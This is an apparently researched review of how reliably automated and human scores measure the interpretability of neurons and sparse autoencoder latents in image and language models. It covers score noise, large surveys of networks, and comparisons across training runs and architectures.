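Across paraphrases, the top ten Pythia latents for detection had a lift of 43, which means about nine of them stayed in the top ten. Across draws, the lift for detection was 2.1 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, and the lift for simulation was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus. Even a lift of 2.1 means that two draws shared, on average, fewer than one of their top ten latents.

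The two explainers' top-ten lists for detection on Pythia shared only one latent, despite an ICC of 0.75. Tied scores may explain this. A detection score based on 20 yes-or-no answers, ten for each group, moves in steps of 0.05, and the standard deviation between latents in this experiment was only about 0.06. Many latents must therefore have had the same score, and the choice among them is arbitrary. A test with more questions would produce fewer ties.

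### Single scores and averages

The human ratings of image networks were better suited to comparing networks than to picking out single units, and the same can be true of automated scores. If a scorer gets 80% of 20 independent answers right for each latent, the standard error of a single latent's score is about 0.09, while that of the average over 250 such latents is about 0.09/√250, or 0.006.

Sampling the latents from a much larger dictionary also adds some error. If the latents' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the total standard error of the average is still below 0.01. A difference of 0.03 between two dictionaries would then be about two and a half times its standard error. Data that support this comparison could still be of little use for choosing the ten best latents.

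Choosing the top latents also favours the lucky ones. On average, the fraction of a latent's lead that survives in a new draw is equal to the ICC. With an ICC of 0.18, a latent that scores 0.10 above average in one draw should be only about 0.02 above average in the next. Averaging several draws helps. If the errors in different draws are independent, the reliability of an average over *m* draws is

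m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

To reach 0.75, detection would need 14 draws on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus.

The right number of test items depends on the question. *C²R* compares training methods by scoring 128 latents from each SAE, each on 15 passages. At 80% correct, the standard error for a single latent is about 0.10. Excluding the error from sampling latents, the standard error of the average is only 0.009, which is small enough for comparing SAEs.

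*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structure, sets a threshold for individual latents instead. Each latent gets 24 to 54 rounds of intruder detection and counts as interpretable if the scorer finds the intruder at least half the time. Even with 24 rounds, a scorer that guessed would reach the threshold in no more than about one case in 1,000. But with 24 rounds the standard error near the threshold is about 10 percentage points, so the test can rule out guessing but can't reliably separate a latent at 50% from one at 60%.

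The scorer can also give the same input different scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models rated the same answers to 29 questions 50 times. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. The models judged answer quality rather than whether passages fit an explanation, so these figures may not apply to interpretability scores. Still, van der Ben and colleagues did not rerun the scorer with everything else fixed, so some of the noise they found between draws may come from Gemini Flash.

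The MIS does not have this problem, because the image-similarity model gives the same output every time. The score can still change with the number of tasks per unit. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet by comparing scores from 1 to 19 tasks with the standard score from 20. They either took the first tasks from a fixed set of 20 or rebuilt the tasks for each number, as would happen in practice. The average difference was below 0.1 even with one task and shrank towards zero as they added tasks, but more slowly when they rebuilt them.

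The shrinking is partly automatic, since a score from 19 of the same 20 tasks has to be close to the full score. Comparing two separate sets of 20 tasks would better test whether the score repeats. But the difference for a single task gives a rough limit, which implies that the standard error of a 20-task score is typically no more than about 0.03 if the tasks are independent. That is small compared with the gap of 0.36 between the highest and lowest groups of GoogLeNet units, but large enough to reorder units with similar scores.

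### Does the noise hide differences between architectures?

Van der Ben and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that scoring choices account for more variance than SAE architecture, so published comparisons of architectures may reflect differences in scoring. They compared a standard SAE with two other designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. They write that architecture accounts for at most 11% of the variance, in the case of detection on Apertus, but their table lists 15% for that case and 3% or less for all the others.

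These percentages add up to about 100% without including differences between latents, so they can't be shares of the total variance. They also seem to compare two different kinds of variation. For simulation on Pythia, one can approximate the published shares by measuring how much the same latent's score varies with each scoring choice, and how much the three architectures' averages vary.

| Source of variance | Published share | Reconstructed share |
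|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% | 41% |
| Random draw | 50% | 46% |
| Explainer | 5% | 5% |
| Wording | 4% | 5% |
| Architecture | 2% | 2% |

If this reconstruction is right, the analysis compares the noise in single scores with differences between averages over hundreds of latents, and averaging cancels most of that noise. Architecture could therefore look negligible on this measure even if its effect on the averages were easy to detect. On Pythia, simulation scores averaged 0.76 for the standard SAE and 0.60 for Matryoshka. With about 250 latents each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, so the 0.16 gap is about five standard errors.

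Averaging over latents does not remove a shift that affects all of them. Simulation averages on Pythia differed by up to 0.65 between draws, about four times the gap between those two architectures. Such a shift distorts a comparison much less if researchers score both dictionaries on matching draws. The average simulation scores for Pythia and Apertus moved together, so Pythia's lead stayed between about 0 and 0.07 in all five draws.

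The evidence against comparing scores from different papers is therefore stronger than the evidence against comparing architectures within one study. Another published result supports the warning about different papers. Detection averaged 0.62 in the explainer experiment and 0.70 in the paraphrase experiment, even though both used the same Apertus dictionary, corpus, explainer and scorer. That gap is as large as the biggest detection gap between architectures.

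The study has other limits, several of which van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge. They used one scorer and one layer of each network. They tested only some combinations of choices, so they can't tell whether a different corpus would change which architecture scores highest. They also used only one SAE per architecture in each network, and these SAEs were not closely matched. On Apertus, the standard SAE had about 4,100 latents active on a typical token, while the BatchTopK SAE had about 160. Van der Ben and colleagues do not claim that their result holds for all scorers, layers or architectures.

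### A stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check to run before treating a difference in scores as a difference between SAEs:

1. Choose one factor to vary. Random draws are the default, because they are the cheapest to repeat and often the least stable.
2. Run the whole evaluation several times, changing only that factor.
3. Calculate the ICC for each metric. Below 0.5, the scores are unreliable.
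4. Calculate the top-*k* lift between pairs of runs. If it is below 2, the choice of top latents is close to random.

With five draws and four metrics, testing whether a score repeats takes 25 language model calls per latent, or about 6,000 for 239 latents. Passing this test is a minimum requirement for a reliable comparison and does not show that the score is valid.

Researchers should first compare the average scores of the runs, since a large shift between them makes the one-way ICC misleading. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating the one-way, absolute-agreement and consistency ICCs together. If all three are nearly equal, there is probably no shift. If the consistency ICC is clearly higher than the absolute-agreement ICC, the scores have probably shifted, and researchers should report both ICCs.

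The lift threshold is also too lenient for choosing latents. With 239 latents, two top-ten lists can pass it while sharing less than one latent on average. The number of shared latents is easier to interpret, and someone who plans to study ten latents would probably want at least seven or eight to appear on both lists.

The standard error of the difference is more useful than the ICC for comparing dictionaries. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for language-model tests, recommends reporting paired differences when two models answer the same questions. Latents in different dictionaries don't correspond to each other, but researchers can pair the averages by draw, as in the comparison of Pythia and Apertus.

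A different check is appropriate when the result is an explanation rather than a score. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a bootstrap, which resamples the test data with replacement and repeats the search for a neuron's concept each time. If 70 of 100 resamples give "dog" and 30 give "wolf", the label "dog" is only moderately stable. Because every resample comes from the same data, the method can't show whether the label would stay the same on a new corpus.

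Van der Ben and colleagues also list the minimum that a paper should report:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and type of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating passages and how they were selected |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | The ICC, the top-*k* lift or both |

The list leaves out the scorer, which van der Ben and colleagues kept fixed. Papers should also name the scorer and give the number of test items per latent, because readers need that number to work out the standard error of a single score.

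## Measuring every unit in many networks

Averaging automated scores over many units makes them steadier, so they are better suited to surveys than to picking a single unit to study. Zimmermann and colleagues used the MIS, their automated version of the two-image task, to score more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. Several groups have since surveyed the neurons of language models, but they count different things and disagree about what the counts mean.

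### 70 million units in 835 image networks

Nearly all the networks came from timm, a public library of image models. The networks vary in architecture and training data, but all were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues left out each network's first and last layers, along with any unit whose activation was nearly the same for every photograph. Their experiments took about 1,000 GPU hours.

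The survey covers about 84,000 units per network on average, compared with the 84 per network that people rated in 2023. A sample of 84 is enough to estimate a network's average score to within a few points, but little else. It includes one or two units per layer in a 50-layer network, and only about four units from the network's lowest-scoring 5%.

Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units scored about the same in every network, with the top 5% starting near 0.95 in most of them. The worst units differed much more. Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the distribution of scores in 15 networks and found a single peak in most of them. The networks with the widest spread had a second peak slightly above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The units in this second peak can account for most of the gap between two networks. If 80% of a network's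 units average 0.90 and the other 20% average 0.55, the network averages 0.83.

The four networks with the widest spread are three sizes of ResMLP and a similar network, gMixer-24. They alternate between layers that combine information across channels and layers that combine it across positions in the image. Zimmermann and colleagues show one low-scoring unit from each network, and three of the four come from layers that combine positions. An output of such a layer can correspond to a place in the image instead of a type of content. If the software counted each place as a unit, the photographs that activate that unit most need not look alike, and the second peak would partly reflect how the researchers defined a unit.

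People have confirmed very low scores only in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Asking people to do the two-image task for near-chance units from ResMLP and a few other networks would show whether those units are actually hard to understand. At the earlier estimate of $3.60 per unit, testing 42 units in each network would cost about $150 per network.

### Lower scores in more accurate networks

In 2023, people found units in more accurate classifiers no easier to understand than those in less accurate ones. In the larger survey, more accurate networks tended to score lower. The paper's figure gives a correlation of −0.54 between ImageNet accuracy and average MIS, and a rank correlation of −0.59, while the text gives −0.5 and −0.55. Accuracy accounts for about 29% of the variation between networks (0.54² ≈ 0.29). Input image resolution showed no clear relationship with the scores.

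Some networks combine high accuracy with a high MIS. Zimmermann and colleagues list those that no other network beats on both measures, including these five:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

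The ResNet-50 is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet, and its MIS is only 0.007 lower. A network can therefore be much more accurate without scoring much worse. (The full list also contains scores of 0.985 and 0.39, which must be misprints because they lie far outside the range of network averages.)

Some of the 835 networks are closely related, so they are not independent data points. They include 18 versions of ResNet-50 with different training, and several FlexiViT networks that differ only in whether they were trained for 300, 600 or 1,200 passes through the data. If all 835 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.54 would run from −0.59 to −0.49. If they provide only as much information as 60 independent networks, it runs from −0.70 to −0.33. Both intervals are entirely negative, but the correlation could come from differences between families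 of networks. For example, if transformers are more accurate than convolutional networks and also have lower MIS, accuracy and MIS will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

Researchers could partly test this with the existing scores by checking whether the correlation also holds within families, such as the 18 versions of ResNet-50. They could also choose one network from each of 30 families and collect human ratings for 84 units per network, which would cost about $9,100.

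Another possibility is that the MIS is worse at capturing what accurate networks respond to. Suppose a unit responds to musical performances, and its top photographs show a violinist, a drum kit and a microphone on an empty stage. A person might easily see the theme, but an image-similarity model might give the photographs low similarity scores. If accurate networks have more units like this, the MIS will underestimate how interpretable those networks are.

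The evidence on this is mixed. Zimmermann and colleagues show four units that people understood better than the MIS predicted. Three come from later parts of their networks, where features are probably more complex, but the fourth comes from the first block of a vision transformer. Two of the four come from the third block of DenseNet-201, but so do three of the four units that the MIS overrated. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found lower scores for newer general-purpose networks when people did the task, so a fault in the similarity model is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

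A direct check would use pairs of units with the same MIS, one from GoogLeNet and one from a highly accurate network. If people do better on the units from accurate networks, the MIS underrates them. For a gap of *d* percentage points and a standard deviation of 15 points between units, the number of units needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (2.8 × 15 / d)²

where 2.8 is the constant for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. A gap of 5 points requires about 140 units in each group, which would cost about $1,000 in total.

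### Layer type, depth and width

Zimmermann and colleagues also compared layers. Linear layers scored highest, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. The differences were small but mostly statistically significant, as expected with so many networks. If network averages have a standard deviation of 3 points and each of two layer types appears in 400 networks, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points, so a difference of half a point, or one answer in 200, would be significant.

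The comparison between convolutional layers and batch normalisation has a further problem. In a trained network, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number *a* and adds another, *b*, so y = ax + b. If *a* is positive, the photographs that activate the channel most are the same before and after this step. If *a* is negative, the order reverses, so the strongly and weakly activating images swap places. Swapping them turns

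s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)

into exactly the same sum in a different order. A channel should therefore have the same MIS on both sides of a batch normalisation layer, apart from small differences in how the software assembles the tasks. The published gap must come from somewhere else, such as networks that lack one of the two layer types, or software that counts an activation function as part of the normalisation.

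For the other layer types, people could rate units from both types in the same networks. To confirm a half-point difference, they would have to rate about 14,000 units of each type, which would cost about $100,000. It would be more sensible to decide first how large a difference matters in practice, as the 2023 study did when it chose 10 points.

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated their main correlations from averages, which makes the effects of depth and width look much larger than they are. They sorted layers into 30 bins by relative depth and into five by relative width, averaged the scores in each bin, and correlated the averages. An appendix gives the correlations for individual layers.

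| Relationship with MIS | Correlation of bin averages | Correlation of individual layers |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, convolutional and linear | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Depth, batch normalisation | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Depth, layer normalisation | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Depth, group normalisation | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Width, convolutional and linear | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Width, batch normalisation | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Averaging removes the scatter between layers but keeps most of the trend. Suppose width explains only 1% of the variation between layers, which is a correlation of 0.10. If each of five bins contains 1,000 layers, scatter barely affects the averages, and their correlation with width will be about 0.95. The 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers is therefore a poor measure of how much width matters. The figure of 0.26 is more informative, and it means that width accounts for about 7% of the variation. The rank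 correlation between the five averages was 0.70, but shuffling five numbers at random gives a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, almost a quarter of the time.

Interpretability scores start high, fall over the first fifth of a network, rise steadily and then drop again in the last tenth, so it is also too simple to say that deeper layers are more interpretable. A human study could check this pattern by rating units from several depths in the same networks, including both ends.

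Zimmermann and colleagues related the width result to superposition. A wider layer has more room to give each concept its own unit, so they took the result as a hint that widening layers could make networks easier to understand. But they note that width may vary with other properties, such as depth. Researchers could control for depth by rating units from wide and narrow layers at the same depth. To find out whether widening a layer has an effect, though, they would have to train networks that differ only in width and have people rate the units.

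### Sparse autoencoders in image networks

Zimmermann and colleagues tried SAEs on only two layers. The GoogLeNet layer already had an average MIS of 0.912, and neither of the two SAE designs improved on it much. The ResNet-50 layer started at 0.854, and the score rose to between 0.892 and 0.922 with SAEs that had ten times as many latents as the layer had units. Most of that gain was already present when about 140 latents were active on an average input.

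The paper concludes that SAEs and the original layers don't differ systematically. That is fair for two layers with different results, but it isn't evidence that SAEs don't help. The GoogLeNet layer had little room to improve, since even the best units in most networks score only about 0.95. The gain in ResNet-50 needs a control, because Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs can come close to trained ones on language-model scores. Researchers could calculate the MIS for an SAE with a random encoder, then have people rate units from the original layer, the trained SAE and the random one without knowing which is which.

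### Early surveys of language-model neurons

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes an early use of random controls, a 2013 study in which Szegedy and colleagues found that individual neurons in image networks seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. If that is true of a network, good scores for its neurons are not evidence that neurons are the right units to study.

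In OpenAI's 2023 survey of GPT-2 XL, the share of neurons that counted as interpretable depended on the threshold. About 0.3% scored at least 0.8. Cammarata, who started the project, now puts the share at 1.7%, or about 5,200 neurons, by its most generous measure. He also points out that in *Towards Monosemanticity* the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on the rubric because the human rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

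*autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* compared automated scores for neurons, random directions and the entries of a learned dictionary. The dictionary entries scored highest, and they still scored clearly higher than the other two when their negative bias was removed. This bias is a number added to each activation that pushes weak activations to zero. Part of the dictionary entries' advantage could have come from it, because it removes much of the noise from the activations a rater has to predict, and it might raise the scores of neurons and random directions too. The first 30 or so principal components (the directions in which activity varies most) were also highly interpretable, but the remaining 2,000 were not noticeably better than neurons.

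In 2024, the research group Transluce published descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The descriptions averaged 0.61 on Transluce's automated quality score, compared with 0.55 for descriptions people had written for a subset of neurons. This suggests the automated descriptions are about as good as human ones, but it doesn't show that most neurons are easy to understand, because even a perfect description of an incoherent neuron may be long and hard to use.

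### The 2026 surveys

Researchers using newer models and methods report much higher figures. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and gives no sample size or random baseline with the 90% figure. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures at strong activations, but he notes that these samples were small.

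A "job" here can be quite broad. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and counts the later meanings as offshoots of one job. Another neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A tool that looked only at the preceding text also reported some unrelated jobs for this neuron, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

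Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. A neuron could respond positively to ships and negatively to Korean text, and each pole would still have one meaning. If 90% of poles have one main meaning and a neuron's two poles are independent, 81% of neurons have one main meaning at each pole, and in many of those neurons the two meanings could be unrelated. Separating the poles is reasonable if the network uses them for different purposes, but the result isn't comparable with those of earlier surveys that rated whole neurons.

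Tigges and colleagues studied what part each neuron plays in the circuits of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with by far the largest effect. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

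They also tested how much the model depends on weak activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss starts at 2.0, that is an increase of 0.058, which makes the correct token about 6% less likely on average. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so descriptions of strong activations cover much of what affects the model's predictions.

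AI agents wrote the descriptions by running experiments on the neurons, and another model judged them. Tigges and colleagues report that the judge told activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the judge simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description, and putting these into the model undid 73% of the reversible damage from switching the neuron off. The second result is stronger evidence because it depends on when and how strongly the neuron activates within a passage.

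Tigges and colleagues included random directions as baselines in their analysis of circuits. The same control would be useful for the descriptions. If agents' descriptions of random directions also reached 95%, the figure would reflect the agents' skill and the ease of the test, not anything special about neurons.

Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and other models add to the output. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so its output is bound to be more consistent than the inputs that activate it. They translated these contributions into tokens and found that 1% or fewer of the neurons add two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Translating random vectors into tokens in the same way would show how often the method finds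 a single concept where there is none.

The anonymous *Neuron Persona Library* covers every neuron in a model, but measures something much narrower. Each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B was amplified in both directions, and each time the model was asked "Who are you?". In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. A sample of 84 neurons, tested in both directions, would produce about six such replies, too few to show which layers they come from.

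A language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the replies, and no person checked its labels. When 580 of the clearest cases were rerun in three different batches, 536 gave the same result. But the experiment used only one prompt, and it began with a push about 25% larger than the typical size of the model's internal state at that point. The description of the method doesn't mention a comparison with random directions of the same size. Without one, we can't conclude from the 3.9% that these neurons normally have anything to do with identity.

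### Replies about sparsity and data

inneratom-ai tested whether the sparsity that Tigges and colleagues found holds in other models. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured the share of neurons each model must keep active to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold. It rose sixfold in Qwen3 and 1.4-fold in Granite, although those families covered narrower ranges of size.

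inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they left untouched a shared expert that is always active. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. For example, a shared expert with 512 neurons would give (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512), or 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. The model is still sparse, but less so than the original figure suggests.

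The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons' strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens, but the router had already sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

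testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that these results depend on the text that researchers use. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations, so success on ordinary text may not be enough. The post suggests testing neurons on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should help predict what the model will do better than just reading the prompt.

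The post contains no experiment, but earlier evidence supports its concern. For example, one latent's explanation changed from bacteria to computer viruses when van der Ben and colleagues changed the corpus. Running the same neuron descriptions on the kinds of text the post suggests would test the argument directly, and people could check the passages where the descriptions fail.

### Disagreements about measures and about networks

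Part of the conflict arises because the two sides count different things. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes neurons as polysemantic because each activation contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. Shone and Dunlap count only what a neuron adds to the output. Their "John" neuron fits both accounts, because it has one effect but the model uses it to recall two unrelated facts.

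How to treat weak activations also depends partly on what a researcher wants to measure. Researchers can reasonably ignore them when studying what a neuron mostly does, but may not be able to ignore them when looking for a rare dangerous behaviour, because an effect that barely changes the average loss can still matter on a few inputs.

Researchers disagree about whether networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures are related meanings that grew from a common origin. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also doubts that neurons share concepts through superposition, for theoretical reasons. She expects superposition in the residual stream, where there is more need to save space, but thinks having it everywhere would cause too much interference. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, treat superposition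 as the reason neurons are hard to interpret.

People could test this by judging how closely related pairs of meanings are, without knowing where the meanings came from. Some pairs would come from the same neuron and others from two neurons picked at random in the same layer. If Cammarata is right, people should rate the same-neuron pairs as much more closely related. The ratings should be about the same for both groups if networks combine concepts arbitrarily. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim, which could include this comparison.

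It is also unclear how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% comes from the networks. Cammarata credits both better tools and modern models, but the definition of success also changed. Researchers could separate these effects by applying the 2026 methods to GPT-2 XL and the 2023 methods to Qwen3-32B, with random directions in both tests. If GPT-2 XL's neurons also reached about 90%, most of the rise would come from the change in methods.

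## Tracking interpretability through training and design changes

The networks in a survey differ in many ways at once, so a survey can't show what makes units easier or harder to understand. Researchers can get closer to an answer by following one network as it trains, or by training networks that differ in a single design choice. Both approaches repeat the same measurement many times. The first scores the network at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of its weights saved during training. The second needs several training runs of each design, because two runs of the same design also differ by chance.

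Tracking interpretability through training soon becomes unaffordable with human raters. ResNet-50 has about 26,500 convolutional channels. At $3.60 per unit, rating them all would cost about $95,000 for one checkpoint and $9.5 million for 100. Rating a random sample of 84 units at each of the 100 checkpoints would cost about $30,000, but a sample that small could only detect a large change in the network's average, not show which layers changed. With the MIS, scoring every unit at 100 checkpoints takes about 100 hours on one graphics processor.

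### One ResNet-50 over 100 epochs

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and calculated the MIS of its units before training and after every epoch. The average score was above 0.5 even before training, when many units seemed to respond to colour. It rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy improved.

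Later layers accounted for most of the rise in interpretability in the first epoch, and the earliest layers didn't improve at all. Convolutional and batch normalisation layers behaved alike, as expected if normalisation only rescales each channel.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to understand. The simple detectors would come first because they bring the fastest improvement. Blue in an image, for example, makes a fish slightly more likely. In support, the researchers show the top images for five units, chosen from among those whose scores fell the most. The images have obvious visual themes after the first epoch and are less clear-cut by the end of training. Because of how the units were chosen, and because three of the five are in the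 last convolutional layer, these examples can't show how common the pattern is.

As in the comparison of finished networks, DreamSim could account for part of the decline, because it may underrate units whose images share a concept but look different. People have not rated units from this run, so how much of the decline they would notice is unknown.

The strong negative correlation between accuracy and MIS during training adds little evidence. Any quantity that rises steadily over 99 epochs will correlate negatively with any that falls steadily, and the 99 points come from one run. Another run, architecture or training recipe might produce a different curve.

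### Network Dissection's controlled experiments

Bau and colleagues had already used an automated score in this way in 2017. They mostly studied the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which has 256 channels, in networks trained to recognise places. Their measure, the number of unique detectors, counts the different concepts that the layer's units detect.

In one experiment, they changed the units without changing what the network could do. Suppose one unit's activation is *d*, for dogs, and another's is *c*, for cars. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives two new units:

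(d + c)/√2 and (c − d)/√2

The next layer can reverse the rotation, so the network's output stays exactly the same, but the first new unit responds to both dogs and cars. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 channels, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and it fell less with smaller rotations.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the count dropped in both. When they retrained the layers above a rotated layer, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. A layer's interpretability can therefore change greatly while its usefulness to the network stays almost the same.

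This contradicts the 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that single neurons are no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. The method of checking may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues show a combination that seems to detect heads, judging by its top images, but matches heads less well across the whole dataset. Someone who inspected only top images could easily miss the effect of a rotation.

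Bau and colleagues also scored the layer at different stages of training. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training images. Zhou and colleagues found a unit that detected snowy mountains after only 2,446 steps, a quarter of the way through the first pass. Zimmermann and colleagues took no measurements between the start of training and the end of the first epoch, so their curve may have missed much of this early learning.

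The AlexNet results only partly fit the idea that complex detectors replace simple ones. Units changed what they detected during training, including two that first detected roads and later detected cars and aeroplanes. But Bau and colleagues found no sign that units detected textures or materials before objects or parts. Broden has few labels for simple patterns, and the results cover one layer of an older network, so the question is still open for ResNet-50. Counting colour, texture and object detectors at each ResNet-50 checkpoint would test the idea directly.

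Zhou and colleagues also followed units while retraining a network from recognising objects to recognising places. They found that 54% of the units kept their concept. Some of the others switched to one that looked similar, such as from dogs to horses or from white dogs to waterfalls.

To test training methods, Bau and colleagues trained several versions of the same AlexNet.

| Version | Accuracy | Detectors, compared with the original |
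|---|---|---|
| Three repeats with new random starting weights | About 50.0% | Similar number |
| Without dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| With batch normalisation | 50.5% | Far fewer |

The three repeated training runs show how much the number of unique detectors varies by chance. This makes the fall with batch normalisation more convincing, although the network with batch normalisation was trained only once. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its units as it learns. The layer rescales each channel separately and can't mix them, so any mixing must come from what the network learns. ResNets use batch normalisation throughout and still had more unique detectors than AlexNet, so its effect probably depends on the rest of the design.

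To test the effect of width, Bau and colleagues tripled the layer to 768 channels. The wider network had many more detectors and was only 0.5 percentage points less accurate, but widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few new concepts. The evidence about width is limited because they also removed the layers above and averaged each channel over the image, and because a wider layer has more chances to match a concept.

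### Designs that make neurons easier to understand

Cammarata makes the strongest recent claim that architecture affects interpretability. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost none of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He has since trained a version of the same size on the same data, with changes that other researchers introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in this version are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them generally interpretable at every size. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

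In the essay's opening summary, "easily interpretable" is Cammarata's own description, and he gives no automated score, number of raters or blind comparison to support it. He also says that weak tools had made the original network look worse than it was, so the change from almost none to almost all being easily interpretable reflects better tools as well as a better architecture. When he retrained the original design, he still found messy late layers, which suggests that the architecture matters. People could measure its effect for about $600 by rating 84 last-layer neurons from each version without knowing which version each neuron came from.

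The claim also seems at odds with the MIS results, in which the original InceptionV1 had the highest average score of 835 networks. But an average over all layers can hide a poor last layer, and Cammarata may be applying a stricter standard than the two-image task, which only requires people to recognise a unit's most extreme images.

For language models, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a design that allows only a few neurons to be active at once. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons, then used the description to sort ten activating and ten silent passages. Average accuracy was 0.866, 43% higher than for an ordinary model with the same loss. The ordinary model must therefore have scored about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Matching the loss is useful because a weaker model might have simpler neurons. The gain is much larger than the one raters found for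 SoLU, but the two studies used different tests and different models.

### Comparing SAE designs

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven SAE designs by training more than 200 SAEs on two language models and scoring them on eight measures, including an automated interpretability score similar to detection.

Automated interpretability scores generally rose as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but Karvonen and colleagues note that they often fail to distinguish between designs. Other measures showed much clearer differences. One measured absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stops responding to particular cases. For example, an SAE may learn one latent for pigs and another for all mammals except pigs, because this needs fewer active latents. Another tested whether switching off a few latents could remove an unwanted association, such as a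 classifier's use of gender to guess someone's profession.

The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, led on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. Hierarchical designs like it led by 30–40% on absorption and unwanted associations. The lead on unwanted associations didn't appear in the smaller model, Pythia-160M, which may represent the relevant concepts too weakly.

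For most designs, absorption got worse as dictionaries grew, while interpretability scores improved. Both can happen because the explanation "mammals" fits every passage that activates the mammals-except-pigs latent, and random passages rarely mention pigs. The latent would therefore score almost perfectly even though it doesn't activate on pigs. A researcher who compared designs only by interpretability score would miss this problem.

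SAEs with fewer active latents are often easier to interpret, so a new design may score well only because it is sparser. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend training each design at several levels of sparsity, from 20 to 200 active latents, and comparing the resulting curves. They also scored SAEs at six points during SAE training, up to 500 million tokens, and found that most of the improvement on many measures came in the first 50 million.

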